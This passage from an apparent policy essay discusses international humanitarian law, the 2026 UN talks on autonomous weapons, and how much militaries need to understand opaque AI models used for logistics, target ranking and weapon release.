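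Other duties apply whenever a party to a conflict uses a weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises them as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. The law also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander must therefore foresee, at least roughly, what a weapon will do. Marijan notes that no clear guidelines specify how well commanders must understand their systems.

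The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thinks these duties need reinforcement. ICRC (2019) traced the problem to the user's uncertainty about which target an autonomous weapon will strike, when and where. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if engineers understood what every weight does, because a weapon that searches a wide area for hours may encounter things nobody foresaw. Limiting the search area and time would reduce this remaining uncertainty.

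The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This wording concerns effects, and a military could explain why the launcher classifier would attack lorries on roads without fully explaining its weights. The newer wording in ICRC (2026) goes further, covering weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A strict reading of "functioning" could rule out every large network in an autonomous weapon, while a looser one would only require knowing the system's main cues and how it tends to fail. States would also have to decide whether to ban a weapon that people can predict but not explain, the kind Wood defends.

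ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective wherever it is, but whether a warehouse is a lawful target depends on how the enemy uses it, which a picture may not show. The rule would reduce how much people need to know about a model, because the model would not be used for the hardest judgements.

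### The UN talks of 2026

Several military powers consider existing law sufficient. According to an automatic transcript from the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data.

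These states are right that existing law already covers opaque weapons, and a treaty would not by itself produce the missing test results. But under the existing rules each state judges its own evidence, usually in secret. Turkey's reservation would also keep secret the material most likely to reveal a shortcut, since the launcher classifier's reliance on roads was visible in its training pictures.

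The September meeting followed three years of talks among government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to their chair, Robert in den Bosch, its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Russia and China welcomed the report, so a requirement to understand effects can win wide agreement, at least while it has no legal force. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

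The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The treaty works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The members agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding.

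Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the result and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. For at least the next two years, this process is unlikely to give any military a new legal duty to understand its weapons.

### The cost of waiting

One argument for deploying AI systems before understanding them is that rivals may do so first. Interpretability research may need many years to explain large models and may never fully succeed. A military that waits for it could lose a war to an opponent that didn't wait and accepted more accidents. In his January strategy, Hegseth similarly put the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. Rivals also talk about AI as a competition. Wood quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in it "will become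 the ruler of the world".

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had answered this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority is the same as security. He argued that complex, opaque new technologies will cause accidents and that their owners will sometimes lose control of them. Having superior weapons may deter attacks, but it does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy a new technology, perhaps with lower safety standards, which creates dangers for the country that introduced it.

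Events support Danzig's point that a system also puts its owner at risk. The Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen, and the false report about a Chinese ship almost led American forces to board it. However, a handful of incidents cannot show whether the accidents did more harm than the delay would have.

Competition is a strong reason not to wait for a complete explanation of a model, but a much weaker reason to skip testing, because fielding a system early helps only if the system works. Suppose an army puts the launcher classifier in 500 drones a year before its rival has anything similar. It gains a year of good results in its home region. If the rival then notices that the drones miss launchers in fields, all 500 become far less useful at once, possibly in the middle of a battle. The army could have spent a few weeks trying to fool the classifier first and still kept most of its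 lead.

### One model, three uses

How much a military has to know about a model also depends on what it uses the model for. Suppose an opaque model scores items from reports and sensor data, and is wrong in 5% of its outputs whatever the job. A logistics office uses it to forecast which depots will run short of a part, a headquarters to rank sites for attack, and a drone to decide whether to release a weapon.

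In the logistics office, five depots receive the wrong quantity, and spare stock can cover most of the shortage. In the headquarters, five of 100 proposed sites are wrong. If reviewers catch four of them, the military attacks one wrong site. No one reviews the drone's decisions, so five of every 100 decisions to attack are wrong. To do no worse than the headquarters, the drone's model could be wrong only once in 100 decisions. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 trials without an error to show an error rate below 1%, compared with about 60 for a rate below 5%.

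| Use | What people have to know | Who has to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply forecasts | How wrong recent forecasts were, whether the errors run in one direction, and how much spare stock there is | Logistics officer |
| Ranking targets | How often a proposed site is wrong, how many wrong sites reviewers catch, and what evidence they have apart from the model | Testers, the head of the targeting staff and the reviewers |
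| Releasing weapons | How often it attacks the wrong thing in this terrain, which cues it relies on, how an enemy could exploit them, and what limits its area and time | Testers, the legal reviewer and the commander, all before launch |

The logistics officer can rely on the model's track record, because each month the officer can check whether the last forecast was right. The main danger is that many forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. For example, a model trained on peacetime records might underestimate every depot's need for shells in the first week of a war. The officer therefore needs to know where the training data came from, but doesn't need to be able to interpret the model's weights.

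When a model ranks targets, the result depends as much on the reviewers as on the model. If they approve everything, all five wrong sites get through, and the headquarters is in effect letting the model choose what to attack. Wood and Rebera describe human judgement as a finite resource, and a long target list uses it up. The head of the targeting staff can measure how well the reviewers are still judging by adding known errors to the list and counting how many they catch.

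When the model releases weapons, people have to know everything relevant before launch, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Knowing which cues the model uses matters most in this case, since an enemy will look for them too. The law may classify a drone that can attack by itself as autonomous even if its crew normally approves each strike, because the UN experts' working definition depends on what a system can do, as their chair explained in the UN transcript.

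A military that lacks this knowledge could still use the model for supply forecasts, and for ranking targets if its reviewers have good evidence of their own. It could also confine the armed drone to a place where mistakes are less likely to kill civilians, such as an area of sea closed to civilian ships, provided someone checks that they have left.
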